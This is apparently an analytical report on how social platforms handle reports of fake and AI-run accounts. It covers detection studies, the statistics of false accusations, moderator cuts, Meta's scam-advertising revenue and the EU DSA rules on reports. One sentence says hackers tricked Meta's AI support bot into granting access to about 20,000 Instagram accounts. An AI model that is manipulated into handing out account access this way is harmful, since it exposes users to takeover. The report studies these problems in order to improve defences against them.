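Sign-up records are especially weak evidence when operators get their accounts from someone else. Clemson researchers found 27 Australian accounts that operators had hijacked from real users, so the original registrations were genuine. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably for later use. Outsiders can hardly report a dormant account, because it has no posts to object to.

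Outsiders can also see things that a platform can't. The Iranian operation began on X in 2024 before expanding to Instagram, so someone watching X could have recognised it earlier than Meta. Meta started investigating the Pakistani network after another technology company shared information about it. In Moldova, a Russian operation disguised its opinion surveys as the work of an invented research institute. GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, was the first to draw attention to the institute, and Meta later removed 144 of the operation's accounts, Pages and groups. Meta doesn't say whether GLOBSEC's findings prompted its investigation.

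### Evidence that lies between accounts

The evidence that accounts share an operator is in the similarities between them. A list of 686 accounts, like the one from Clemson, contains 234,955 pairs to compare, but a form that accepts one account at a time gives the reporter no way to submit those comparisons.

Making these comparisons properly takes a lot of data, and few outsiders can still collect enough now that platforms have restricted access. In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.57 million tweets by 1.5 million accounts, nearly all from late 2023. They measured how similar pairs of accounts were in their wording, hashtags, links, images and choice of accounts to repost. Rare items counted for more than common ones, because two accounts that both mention Gaza have much less in common than two that keep reposting the same obscure user. They kept only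 about the most similar 1 in 100,000 pairs and looked for groups of accounts connected by these pairs. They found 11 groups of at least six accounts, totalling 541 accounts.

This strict cut-off reduces the risk of accusing people who merely agree with each other. Even so, most of the groups mainly engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals, and the widely shared misleading posts were concentrated in three groups. Coordination alone therefore doesn't show deception, and platforms such as X explicitly allow real people to coordinate in support of a cause.

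Every account in one group had posted the same sentences asking lawmakers to press for de-escalation. The text came from a campaign by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying organisation in the United States. Advocacy organisations often give supporters a message to post, so the copying may have been innocent. But the accounts had written almost nothing else and reposted heavily, so Elmas and colleagues suspected that a bot network had joined the campaign, though they left the question open. A moderator who received a report about one of these accounts would see only an appeal for de-escalation.

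### How language models weaken old clues

Copied text used to be one of the best signs of a network, and X has suspended hundreds of thousands of accounts that relied on it. Operators can now generate text with a language model instead of copying it.

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how much this weakens detection. Researchers seldom know for certain which accounts on a real platform are coordinated, so they had a language model write campaigns about invented organisations and rumours. They added these campaigns to stored real messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app whose channels broadcast to subscribers. They then tested whether several kinds of software could find the added campaigns.

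A detector's score here is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen campaign channel above a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Software that looked for identical text scored 1 when the campaign copied its messages, but only 0.36 to 0.53 when a language model reworded them.

Software that compared the meaning of messages did much better. It scored 1 for every campaign that posted frequently, even when half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. Campaigns that posted less often and made vaguer claims were harder to find. The software scored 0.87 on the hardest one, but hardly any of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign. Catching 80% of the campaign's channels also meant flagging 16.6% of the genuine ones. With ten campaign channels among up to 195 genuine ones, it would correctly flag about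 eight channels and wrongly flag as many as 32.

The software also wrongly flagged some political groups more than others. It flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran and its allies, 2% of Palestinian and other Arab channels, and none of the Israeli ones. Most of the wrongly flagged channels were news aggregators and state-aligned outlets, which resemble each other because they relay the same sources. Some of the groups were small (only eight channels were Israeli), but a platform that used such software to catch quiet networks would risk silencing one political side more than another.

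The researchers also ran a simulation in which genuine channels could read a campaign's posts and respond to them. Some of these channels repeated the campaign's story in their own words, and the software flagged several of them as part of the campaign. The software performed badly throughout the simulation, so this is weak evidence about real platforms. But it's plausible that people a campaign has persuaded come to resemble the accounts that persuaded them.

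Cyabra's chapter in the StratCom report describes similar changes on real platforms. The company compared fake accounts from 2018–2023 with newer ones on X, Facebook, TikTok and VKontakte. The newer accounts mix more with real users, rely less on hashtags, post steadily at low volume, and write comments that match the topic and tone of the post they are responding to. Each change removes evidence that an outsider could once have cited.

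Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report that Cyabra also examined 3,622 profiles discussing the Russian drones that entered Polish airspace in September 2025 and judged 22% of them fake. Cyabra sells this kind of detection, and their chapter gives no error rate. If Cyabra's method caught 90% of fake profiles and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine ones, about 145 of the 797 profiles it called fake would belong to real people.

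Language models weaken the platform's evidence less than they weaken outsiders' evidence. Every network of coordinated inauthentic behaviour in Meta's August 2026 report used generative AI in some form. One operation based in Israel had more than 1,000 Instagram accounts and used an AI service to mass-produce comments that fitted the conversation. Meta says it found all these networks through behaviour, technical indicators and links between accounts, and concludes that such detection still works. This overstates the evidence, because Meta can describe only the networks it found. But a login record doesn't change when an operator starts using a better language model, so the gap between what outsiders and platforms can prove has probably widened.

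### How often detectors are wrong

Detectors trained on older bots can fail on new ones. In *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, Ng and Carley (2025) tested a detector, which has an accuracy of about 90%, on 45,745 simulated accounts whose posts came from a language model. The detector scored each account from 0 to 1, with scores near 1 indicating a bot. The average score was 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.43. A spread that wide on this scale requires many scores near the two ends, so the detector evidently scored many of the accounts as human and others as clearly bots.

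These accounts never posted on a real platform, and they differed from both real bots and real people. For example, they rarely swore or expressed strong feelings. A detector trained on such accounts might therefore do much better. Ng and Carley didn't test whether human readers could tell them apart from real users.

Software that looks for machine-written text judges posts one at a time, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis think it has limited reliability for short social media posts in several languages. Their own classifier scored 0.96 at separating their simulated channels' posts from real ones, but the test was unusually easy because a single known model had written all the simulated posts. The classifier also scored 0.66 at separating two sets of real posts from different months, so some of its success probably came from changes in the news.

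Even an obvious sign of AI-generated text leads to false accusations. A platform that suspended every account for posting "as an ai language model" would have been wrong about three times out of four in the sample that the fox8 researchers checked by hand. A perfect text detector wouldn't solve this problem, because a genuine user may have a chatbot write their posts.

Moderation that combines software with human reviewers also makes mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, about one in ten of the items it removed was removed in error, or less than one in 1,000 of all items people posted. The first figure is more useful for deciding whether to trust a removal, because the second compares the same mistakes with everything posted, which makes the system look almost flawless. Both figures cover posts and other content, so the error rate for suspended accounts may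 be quite different.

### How sure a platform has to be

The evidence threshold for takedown notices applies to suspensions as well. If *C_fp* is the cost of suspending a genuine account (a false positive) and *C_fn* the cost of leaving a fake one up (a false negative), the platform should suspend an account when the probability *p* that it is fake is high enough:

*p* > *C_fp* / (*C_fp* + *C_fn*).

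If a wrongful suspension is as bad as a missed fake, the evidence threshold for suspending an account is 50%. Meta uses a threshold of 95% before banning advertisers for fraud, according to Horwitz (2025). That threshold implies that one wrongful suspension is as bad as 19 missed fakes, because 0.95 / 0.05 = 19.

In an invented example, researchers have a list of 10,000 suspicious accounts, of which 10% are fake. Their detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine accounts. The platform then checks the flagged accounts against its own records, which link 80% of the fakes to a common operator, but also 4% of the genuine accounts, perhaps because their owners share an office network.

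| Accounts | Fake | Genuine | Share that is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suspects | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Those the detector flags | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| Those the platform's records also link | 720 | 18 | 97.6% |

A third of the accounts the detector flags are genuine. Genuine accounts outnumber fakes nine to one, so even a small error rate produces hundreds of false accusations. A platform that requires 95% confidence before acting would be right to reject a report that relied on this detector alone.

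The odds that a suspect is fake start at 1 to 9. The detector flags fakes 18 times as often as genuine accounts (90% against 5%), so a flag raises the odds to 2 to 1. The platform's evidence is 20 times as likely for a fake account as for a genuine one, which raises the odds to 40 to 1, a probability of 97.6%. A 95% threshold requires odds of 19 to 1, which the detector's flag alone does not reach.

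This works only if the two kinds of evidence are independent. If the detector flags new accounts and the platform also treats newness as suspicious, the platform is counting the same fact twice. The result also depends heavily on the starting odds. If only 1% of the suspects were fake, the detector would raise the probability to just 15%, and the platform's records would then raise it to 78%. A researcher without access to login records can therefore still make a valuable contribution by choosing suspects carefully.

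If 97.6% of the accounts on a list of 686 were correctly identified as fake, about 17 would still be genuine. Their owners could lose their contacts, photographs and perhaps income. Wrongful suspensions have received less outside scrutiny than wrongly removed posts. The Oversight Board is now reviewing, for the first time, Meta's approach to disabling accounts, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*.

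The figure of 17 assumes that errors on different accounts are independent. In a network case, the same inference often covers every account on the list, so if the researchers have mistaken a group of volunteers for a network, all 686 suspensions are wrong. A 1 in 41 chance of that also averages 17 wrongful suspensions, but the platform would usually make no mistake and occasionally make a disastrous one. That gives it a good reason to be more cautious about networks than about individual spam accounts.

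Judging accounts separately makes a network look less harmful than it is. The Clemson accounts had about 24 followers each, so missing any one of them would have done almost no harm, but together they had published more than 130,000 posts.

A platform can also act on weaker evidence by choosing a milder measure. If it asks an account holder to confirm a phone number, a genuine user loses a few minutes instead of the account. At odds of 2 to 1 that the account is fake, this is worthwhile as long as bothering a genuine user is less than twice as bad as missing a fake. It won't stop every operator, since Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that sellers offer phone verification for a few euro cents.

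### When the rules don't cover the deception

A moderator has to judge how likely it is that an account breaks the platform's rules as written. An outsider may prove that the account is deceptive without showing that it breaks those rules.

Scam reports are a comparable case. Police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams targeting people there. Meta's staff concluded that only 23%, or about 34, violated its policies, according to internal documents that Horwitz described for Reuters. Meta wrote in a presentation that the rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". These included offers of 80% off a designer brand, promotions for fake concert tickets, and job advertisements from accounts falsely claiming to be large technology companies.

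The police were credible and Meta's staff had examined the list, so neither a poor reputation nor a lack of review can explain the result. In another case, Meta's staff found $250,000 worth of cryptocurrency advertisements from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister, but according to an internal document, the company's policies wouldn't flag it. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had removed the advertisements for other reasons, and that the documents gave a selective picture of its work against fraud.

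Fake accounts have benefited from gaps in platform rules, such as TikTok's exception for fan accounts. X's rules in 2024 also did not explicitly ban AI-driven fake accounts. In such cases, more evidence about who runs an account may not help.

Narrow rules are useful because a ban on anything that seems misleading would give moderators enormous discretion and make it hard for genuine users to know what is allowed. But although reporters have to overcome missing evidence themselves, the platform writes the rules, so it can close a gap that an outsider points out and is responsible for doing so.

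### Why many reports may count as one

Reports can be part of a manipulation campaign. Someone who controls hundreds of fake accounts could use them to report a critic as a bot, and real people can organise to do the same. If platforms suspended accounts after a certain number of complaints, they would give these people an easy way to silence opponents.

Suppose one honest report doubles the odds that an account is fake, and the odds start at 1 to 9. Ten independent reports would multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, which raises the probability from 10% to 99%. If the ten reports come from one operator, or from friends acting on the same request, they may contain no more information than one report, which would raise the probability only to 18%. A platform that can't tell these situations apart has reason to discount a sudden wave of complaints.

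Honest people also organise to report accounts. Horwitz describes how a hacker took over the Facebook account of a Royal Canadian Air Force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam to people who trusted her. She reported the account several times, and dozens of her friends reported it repeatedly at her request. She estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports. By the time Meta took the account down, a former colleague had lost C$40,000, and the scam had defrauded at least four other military colleagues.

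Dozens of people had reported one account at one person's request, which is also what an organised attack looks like, so the number of reports couldn't settle the matter. Login records might have settled it by showing whether the account was suddenly being used from an unfamiliar device. Meta declined to comment, so it's unclear whether anyone checked them.

### Could the platform have checked?

An outsider's list of accounts only has to be good enough to justify a search of the platform's own records, though platforms can fairly object that outsiders rarely prove that one operator controls the accounts. In the invented example, a third of the accusations from the researchers' detector were wrong, and a check of the platform's internal data removed nearly all of those mistakes.

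Meta says it independently investigates leads from external partners, and it removed the Pakistani military's network after an industry peer supplied information. Leads like these come from organisations Meta already works with, so they show what it can do with a good tip but not how it treats reports from people it doesn't know.

Internal documents suggest that ordinary users fare much worse. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that Facebook and Instagram users filed about 100,000 valid reports each week about scammers who had messaged them. Horwitz found that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports and hoped to reduce the share to 75%. The staff considered the reports valid, so a lack of merit can't explain the result. The estimate is a few years old and concerns scams, which may not have involved AI-run accounts. Stone said that Meta had since substantially expanded its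 staff working on scam advertising.

Meta has described its performance very differently in public. It told Canada's parliament that it had disabled more than two billion fake accounts in one year and found over 99% of them before any user reported them, according to openparliament.ca. Both claims can be true because the 99% covers only accounts that Meta disabled. A fake account that a hundred people reported and Meta left up doesn't lower the figure.

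The objection that an outside report lacks proof is strongest when the report names one account and its operator has been careful. It is much weaker for the Clemson network, whose accounts had posted the name of the model that wrote their replies. X could have compared the accounts' login records after the first few of these posts, but it is not known whether it did.

A platform can check a long list without investigating every account from scratch. For example, it could pick 20 accounts at random from a list of 686 and look for a common operator. If it finds one behind all 20, and its records are reliable, it can be 95% confident that the same operator controls at least 86% of the list. It would then have good reason to check the other accounts before suspending them. If it finds no link, the operator may have hidden it well, and the platform would have to decide whether to investigate further.

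## Staff, review costs and lost revenue

Platforms need people to check reported accounts, and X and TikTok have far fewer moderators than they had two or three years ago. This shortage could explain why so many reports lead to no action, although the published staffing figures cover moderation in general, not work on fake accounts or AI-run networks.

### Fewer moderators

The DSA requires large platforms to publish how many moderators they have and which languages those moderators speak. X had 2,294 moderators worldwide in late 2023, according to Dutch News' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023). Within about six months it cut the team by almost 20%, and EU regulators asked it for details, according to the European Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* (2024). That left 1,849, according to Social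 Media Today's *Does X now have a lot fewer moderators than other apps*. By late 2025 at the latest, X had 1,275 moderators, 44% fewer than in 2023, according to one of its DSA reports. X had already cut around 80% of its total staff in 2022.

English is the primary language of 1,117 of those 1,275 people. Languages of the Global South are especially understaffed on X, where their proportional share of moderators averages 7.5% of what English gets, compared with 55% on YouTube, according to *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*. The operators of AI-generated accounts don't have this problem, since a language model can write posts for the Philippines about as easily as for the United States.

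Social Media Today reports that TikTok cut its EU moderators by 41%, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026. Each now covers about 50,000 EU users. TikTok cut more trust-and-safety jobs that summer in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe (The Straits Times, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). By November, dismissed moderators were contesting their replacement by AI (Elton, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, 2026).

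In 2024 Meta had about 15,000 content reviewers worldwide, including contractors. Google, which owns YouTube, had people evaluating content in all 24 official EU languages in 2023, according to DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023). Reviewer counts aren't directly comparable across companies, because TikTok counts people assigned to the EU while X and Meta count people worldwide.

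An X representative defended the cuts to Euronews (2024), saying that automated tools were more effective than people and that X had hired more staff for its threat disruption team. That could be a sensible change for tackling AI-run networks, because connecting hundreds of accounts takes an investigation, and X could lose a thousand reviewers of individual posts without getting worse at investigating. But X didn't say how many people it had hired.

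### The cost of reviewing reports

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 reports a week and each takes five minutes to review. Reviewing them all takes about 8,300 hours a week. If a full-time reviewer spends 35 hours a week on reports, the platform needs about 240 reviewers. At an assumed $30 an hour, they cost about $13 million a year, or $2.50 per report.

This example uses Meta's estimate of how many valid scam reports it received each week in 2023. Reviewing them all would have taken only 1.6% of the 15,000 reviewers Meta had a year later.

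But reviewers can't pick out the valid reports without reading the others. If one report in ten were valid, they would have to read a million a week, which would take about 2,400 people and cost $130 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of Meta's annual revenue. X earned only $710 million from advertising in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today, so the same cost would be about 9% of its annual advertising revenue at that rate. Lack of money is therefore a much better excuse for X than for Meta, though X presumably receives fewer reports.

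A network takes far longer to review than a single post. At five minutes each, the 686 accounts in the Clemson network would take a reviewer 57 hours, and the reviewer might still clear all of them. If a specialist with access to login records needed a week to investigate the network properly, an ordinary reviewer could close 420 reports in that time. Checking 20 accounts from each reported list first would take less than two hours per list and show which lists need the full investigation. But a manager who judges the team by how many reports it closes still has little reason to assign anyone to a network.

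Removing accounts without a proper check doesn't necessarily save work, because users can appeal. According to the European Commission, EU users appealed 165 million moderation decisions directly to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them. Most of those decisions had nothing to do with AI-run accounts, but a person or software had to review each one again.

### Software that decides reports

Meta is replacing human reviewers fastest. In March 2026 it announced that it would rely less on outside moderation companies, such as Accenture, and more on AI tools that use large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

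Three months later the Financial Times reported how far the change had gone. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, AI was already doing half of the review work, and Meta wanted to raise the share to 90% by the end of the year. A Chinese summary of the same story, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), describes a cut of over 90% in human review only as a possibility, and only for certain types of content. It puts the potential savings at billions of dollars a year.

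Meta (2026) has introduced an AI assistant that answers typical requests in under five seconds and can take reports of scams and impersonation. The assistant could handle reports of account networks better than a form that accepts one account at a time, because it could ask for the other accounts and the reason for linking them. Meta doesn't say whether the assistant asks for this information. The company promises that people will keep a key role in appeals over disabled accounts, but it makes no similar promise to users whose reports it rejects.

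If a language model can assess a report for one cent, reviewing a million reports a week would cost about $520,000 a year instead of $130 million. At that price, a platform could hardly justify closing a report because nobody had looked at it within 48 hours. It would still have to pay for investigations and for the consequences of mistakes.

The software may also detect evidence that a hurried reviewer would miss. In one of Meta's tests, an AI system stopped an account takeover after detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. Each sign looked harmless alone. Evidence against a network is similar but spread over many accounts. Meta also says its new systems caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had found. Meta chose these examples, though, and published no overall error rate.

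Hutchinson describes how hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. Someone who can fool a support bot may also be able to fool software that decides reports, for example to get a critic suspended. Stan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* that Meta had explored cutting some teams by up to 60%, but cancelled a second round of layoffs when its AI agents underdelivered. It isn't clear whether those teams included moderators.

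### Did staff cuts reduce action on reports?

TikTok removed a larger share of reported fake accounts after cutting its moderation staff, which suggests that a lack of staff is not the main problem. In StratCom's 2024 report, TikTok had removed 0.7% of reported fake accounts within five days. In late 2025, with about 40% fewer EU moderators than in October 2024, it removed roughly 7%. Facebook's rate also rose, from 6% to about 25%, before Meta announced its move away from outside reviewers.

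These accounts were mostly commercial bots, and the two rounds used different accounts, so the comparison can't prove that staff are unimportant. TikTok might have removed even more with its old team. But the staff cuts clearly didn't cause the low removal rate, because the rate was even lower before most of the cuts.

TikTok's total removals have grown too. It took down about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, up from about 27.8 million reported a year earlier, although the two counts may not cover the same kinds of material. In 2026, 94.1% of the removals involved no human review. Automation can evidently replace people for bulk removals, but that doesn't help someone whose report needs an investigation.

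The closest thing to a before-and-after test for X is a University of Southern California study of English-language posts from January 2022 to June 2023. Elon Musk bought the company and dismissed most of its staff midway through that period. According to Cohen (2025), in *A Platform Problem*, the researchers found no significant reduction in inauthentic accounts, and those promoting cryptocurrency seemed to become more active. The researchers make no claim about causes, and they measured how many such accounts were active, not how X responded to reports of them.

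X's own DSA report is more useful, because it shows where the remaining moderators work. In its tables of removed and restricted posts, every action that followed a user report came from manual review, while most of the actions X took on its own initiative were automatic. A company that loses half its moderators but keeps its software would therefore neglect reports first and continue removing fake accounts. This matches StratCom's finding that X removed most of the fake accounts on its own but hardly any of those reported.

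Staffing could explain X's pattern, but the same tables are also evidence against a general shortage. Over six months, X removed about 116,000 posts in EU countries for violent speech after users reported them, nearly as many as the 122,000 its software removed. Under its policy on misleading and deceptive identities, it removed four posts after user reports. That count leaves out account suspensions, the more natural response to a fake identity, so X may have done more than it suggests. Still, X has people who read reports, and they spend a great deal of time on posts they can judge one at a time.

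X also handles reports quickly, taking a median of 5.4 hours for the fraud notices it lists under the EU as a whole rather than a single country. It closed 3,085 of these 3,655 notices (84%) because it found no violation. These were formal notices of illegal content, which X has a legal duty to process, not ordinary reports of fake accounts. A backlog can't explain the rejections, but a staff shortage still could, because overworked reviewers may reject reports too hastily. Hiring more people would help only if X also gave them more time for each case or different instructions.

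In its 2025 risk assessment for the EU, X calls its safety measures "proportional to X's capacity". The company decides how large that capacity is. Cutting staff to save money is as much a choice as assigning the remaining staff to other work, even if a moderator with no time for a report experiences the cut as a shortage.

### Detection or reports

Platforms have a good reason to put detection first. One sweep can remove tens of thousands of accounts, as X's did with automated repliers in July 2026, while a reviewer handling reports usually judges one account at a time.

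Suppose a platform has 3,000 hours of staff time to spend. The first 1,000 hours of work on detection remove 80,000 crude fakes. The next 1,000 hours remove 15,000 harder ones, and the third 1,000 only 3,000. Reviewers can check 12,000 reported accounts in 1,000 hours at five minutes each, and half of the reports are correct. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Hours on detection | Hours on reports | Fake accounts removed |
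|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 18,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 92,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 101,000 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 98,000 |

The platform removes the most accounts if it spends most of its time on detection and some on reports. Spending all of it on detection removes slightly fewer, because staff end up working on very difficult cases while users are reporting easier ones. The best split depends on how accurate the reports are. If only one in ten were correct, 1,000 hours on reports would remove 1,200 accounts, and the platform would remove more by ignoring reports entirely.

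Platforms count accounts in their announcements, so a dormant spam bot counts as much as a persona that argues with voters every day. Removing an AI-run network of 300 accounts hardly affects the total. A team with a target for accounts removed would rationally leave the network alone, even if it did more harm than 10,000 bots that nobody reads.

Reviewing reports can also improve detection. X trains its detection models partly on cases that its moderators have reviewed, so a correct decision about one AI-run account could help its software find others that write and behave in the same way. Reported accounts are especially useful because they are the ones the software missed. TikTok wasted such an opportunity when StratCom's researchers shared manipulated posts with it.

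### Scam reports at Meta

The best evidence on commercial motives comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters published in November and December 2025. The documents concern scams and banned products, not political bot networks, so they can show how Meta weighs enforcement against revenue but not how it handles reports of AI-run accounts.

Horwitz reported a failure rate of 96%, which means that Meta correctly handled only about 4,000 of the 100,000 valid scam reports each week in 2023. Meeting its goal of a 75% failure rate would have raised this to 25,000. At five minutes each, the additional 21,000 reports would have taken 50 reviewers. Even if they had to read ten reports to find each valid one, Meta would have needed only about 500 people, so it could have afforded a more ambitious goal.

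Scammers sent these messages for free from fake or hijacked accounts, so Meta earned nothing directly from them, and lost advertising revenue can't explain why it ignored the reports. The documents suggest instead that Meta gave the problem low priority. In 2022 staff discovered a network of at least 100,000 accounts that posed as American soldiers and sent millions of messages a week. That year a document described a "lack of investment" in automated scam detection, and Meta told staff to focus on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because those scams could upset advertisers and public figures.

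Layoffs made matters worse. By early 2023 Meta had dismissed everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. It was also spending so heavily on virtual reality and AI that it ordered safety staff to limit their use of computing power and just "keep the lights on". Meta lacked staff and computing power for this work only because it was spending its money elsewhere.

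Revenue directly affected enforcement when the scammers were advertisers. Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Likely scammers who fell below its 95% certainty threshold for a ban could keep advertising but had to pay higher prices in its ad auctions. Charging more is a reasonable way to make fraud less profitable when the evidence is uncertain, but it also meant that Meta earned more from each suspicious ad it still sold.

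In the first half of 2025, Meta's team that vetted suspicious advertisers wasn't allowed to take measures that would cost the company more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. That limit included revenue lost when honest advertisements were blocked by mistake. Meta also tolerated more violations from big spenders. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes and keep their accounts.

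At Meta, some accounts stayed active even after staff had seen the complaints about them. An employee began circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. Reuters checked five accounts named in one of these reports and found two still active more than six months later. Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them.

Meta's work on advertisers in China comes close to an experiment on the effect of staffing. In 2024 about 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned material. Meta set up a special team and gave it stronger tools, and by the end of the year the share had fallen to 9%. It then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

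Meta changed several things at once, so the team may not deserve all the credit. But the figures suggest that a dedicated team can achieve a lot, and that success is expensive. Meta's sales in China were about $18 billion a year, so a fall of ten percentage points would cost it up to $1.8 billion a year if no honest advertisers replaced the scammers. According to *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025), Meta also reinstated 4,000 suspended Chinese agencies, which brought in $240 million a year, about half of it from advertisements that broke Meta's rules.

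Meta disputes much of this account. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give a corrected number. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said the higher auction prices led to fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. According to Stone, Meta had always intended the China team to be temporary, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

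Stone also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million such advertisements in 2025. The fall in reports may well reflect fewer scams, but people also stop reporting when nothing happens. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questions whether the decline is worth celebrating while Meta fails to act on so many valid reports. It notes that Google removed 415 million scam advertisements in 2024. A higher number can mean stricter enforcement or more scams to remove.

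### What fake accounts are worth to a platform

Fake accounts inflate a platform's user numbers, and their replies may draw real people into arguments that keep them on the site. X has a particular reason to care about this, because its audience in the EU is shrinking and removing fake accounts could make the decline look worse.

Removing fake accounts also has commercial benefits. Advertisers pay to reach people who can buy something, and users may leave if they suspect that most replies come from machines. Rob Leathern, who used to run Meta's business integrity operations, told Lazarus that advertising becomes less effective for every advertiser when people stop trusting it. X publicises its sweeps of fake accounts, so it evidently sees some value in removing them, or at least in being known for it.

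These benefits are mostly long-term, and a platform shares them with its users, advertisers and competitors, while the cost of a review or a lost customer appears immediately in its own accounts. Meta's documents, for example, show that it planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods only gradually, from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% in 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. The company expected fines of up to $1 billion, but the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk earned it $3.5 billion every six months.

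Political AI-run networks bring in hardly any money compared with fraudulent advertisers. The Chinese operators who posed as Taiwanese volunteers spent about $15,000 on Facebook advertisements, which Meta earned about every three seconds in the first half of 2025. A few hundred accounts also make no visible difference to the size of a platform with hundreds of millions of users. Lost revenue is therefore a weak explanation for ignored reports of political networks, though it is a convincing one for Meta's leniency towards fraudulent advertisers.

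Low priority better explains those cases. Meta concentrated on fake celebrities and brands because the people and companies affected could complain and take their business elsewhere. It now says its AI systems have cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. An account posing as an invented voter, with a generated portrait, impersonates no real person who could complain. The Clemson network earned X almost nothing and did it little commercial harm, so X had hardly any financial reason to protect the network or to pay a specialist to spend a week investigating it.

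## Laws and proposals that would make platforms act on reports

A law can give platforms a reason to do work that earns them nothing. The EU's DSA requires them to answer reports of illegal content and to reconsider their answers. The US Take It Down Act requires them to remove certain intimate images within 48 hours. A ruling by Brazil's Supreme Court, the only one of the three that mentions fake accounts, makes platforms liable for damage if they ignore a notice without good reason.

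| | DSA, Articles 20–23 | Take It Down Act | Brazilian ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Anyone, if the content is illegal | The person in the image, or someone authorised to act for them | Anyone, including people who don't use the platform |
| What the platform must do | Decide, explain, and reconsider on request | Remove the image and known identical copies | Remove unlawful content, or show reasonable doubt after a careful check |
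| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 48 hours | None fixed |
| Penalty | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Up to $53,088 per violation | Damages, owed jointly with whoever posted the content |

### A duty to answer

Under the DSA, anyone who reports illegal content is entitled to a decision, and Article 20 lets them complain for free if the platform leaves the content up. They have at least six months to complain, and the platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, so a complaint can get a person to review a report that software rejected. Users whose accounts the platform suspended, including real people mistaken for bots, have the same right to complain.

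Reporters can complain under Article 20 only if they sent a "notice", which in the DSA means a notice of illegal content. Someone who used the ordinary reporting menu to flag 300 accounts of invented voters as spam probably can't complain. A lawyer might argue otherwise, because the article also covers decisions about content that breaks the platform's own terms, but that part mainly protects users whose content or accounts were restricted.

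If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the reporter take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Its decision doesn't bind the platform, but the platform must pay all the body's fees if the reporter wins. A reporter who loses doesn't have to reimburse the platform unless they manifestly acted in bad faith.

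These fees could make reading reports cheaper for a platform than rejecting them unread. Suppose a body charges $100 per dispute. At $2.50 per review, the figure from the staffing example, one dispute costs as much as 40 reviews. Reading reports would then save the platform money if more than one unread rejection in 40 led to a dispute that a proper reading would have prevented. Few people will file a dispute over a spam account, but an organisation with hundreds of well-documented notices might. Even then, a decision after 90 days would come too late for most election campaigns.

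Article 22 gives priority to notices from trusted flaggers. According to the text published by the Council of the EU, a national regulator awards this status to organisations that are independent of platforms, report carefully and accurately, and have particular expertise in "detecting, identifying and notifying illegal content". A group that specialises in AI-run account networks could qualify if it concentrated on networks that commit fraud, impersonate real people or spread sanctioned media. Debunk.org already works this way with fake doctors. The status wouldn't give priority to a notice about accounts posing as invented voters, even from an expert group, because those accounts' posts are usually legal.

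Trusted flaggers also have a reason to avoid difficult cases. A platform that receives many imprecise or poorly supported notices from a trusted flagger must tell the regulator. If the regulator sees grounds for an investigation, it suspends the organisation's status until the investigation is over, and all the organisation's reports lose priority. This risk is small for organisations that report fake pharmacies but larger for those that report suspected networks, because the decisive evidence of a network is in the platform's login records, which they cannot see.

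The EU could extend Article 22 to breaches of platforms' own rules. That would reduce the advantage that fraud reports now have over reports of political networks, but it would also let government regulators choose who gets priority when reporting lawful political speech. A more modest option, which needs no new law, is for a flagger who finds a few illegal posts in a network to describe the other accounts in the same notice. When HateAid reported posts as illegal, Meta removed nearly all of them for breaking Facebook's own rules instead, so a notice about illegal content can also lead a platform to enforce its own rules. Nobody seems to have tested whether platforms would look at the other accounts.

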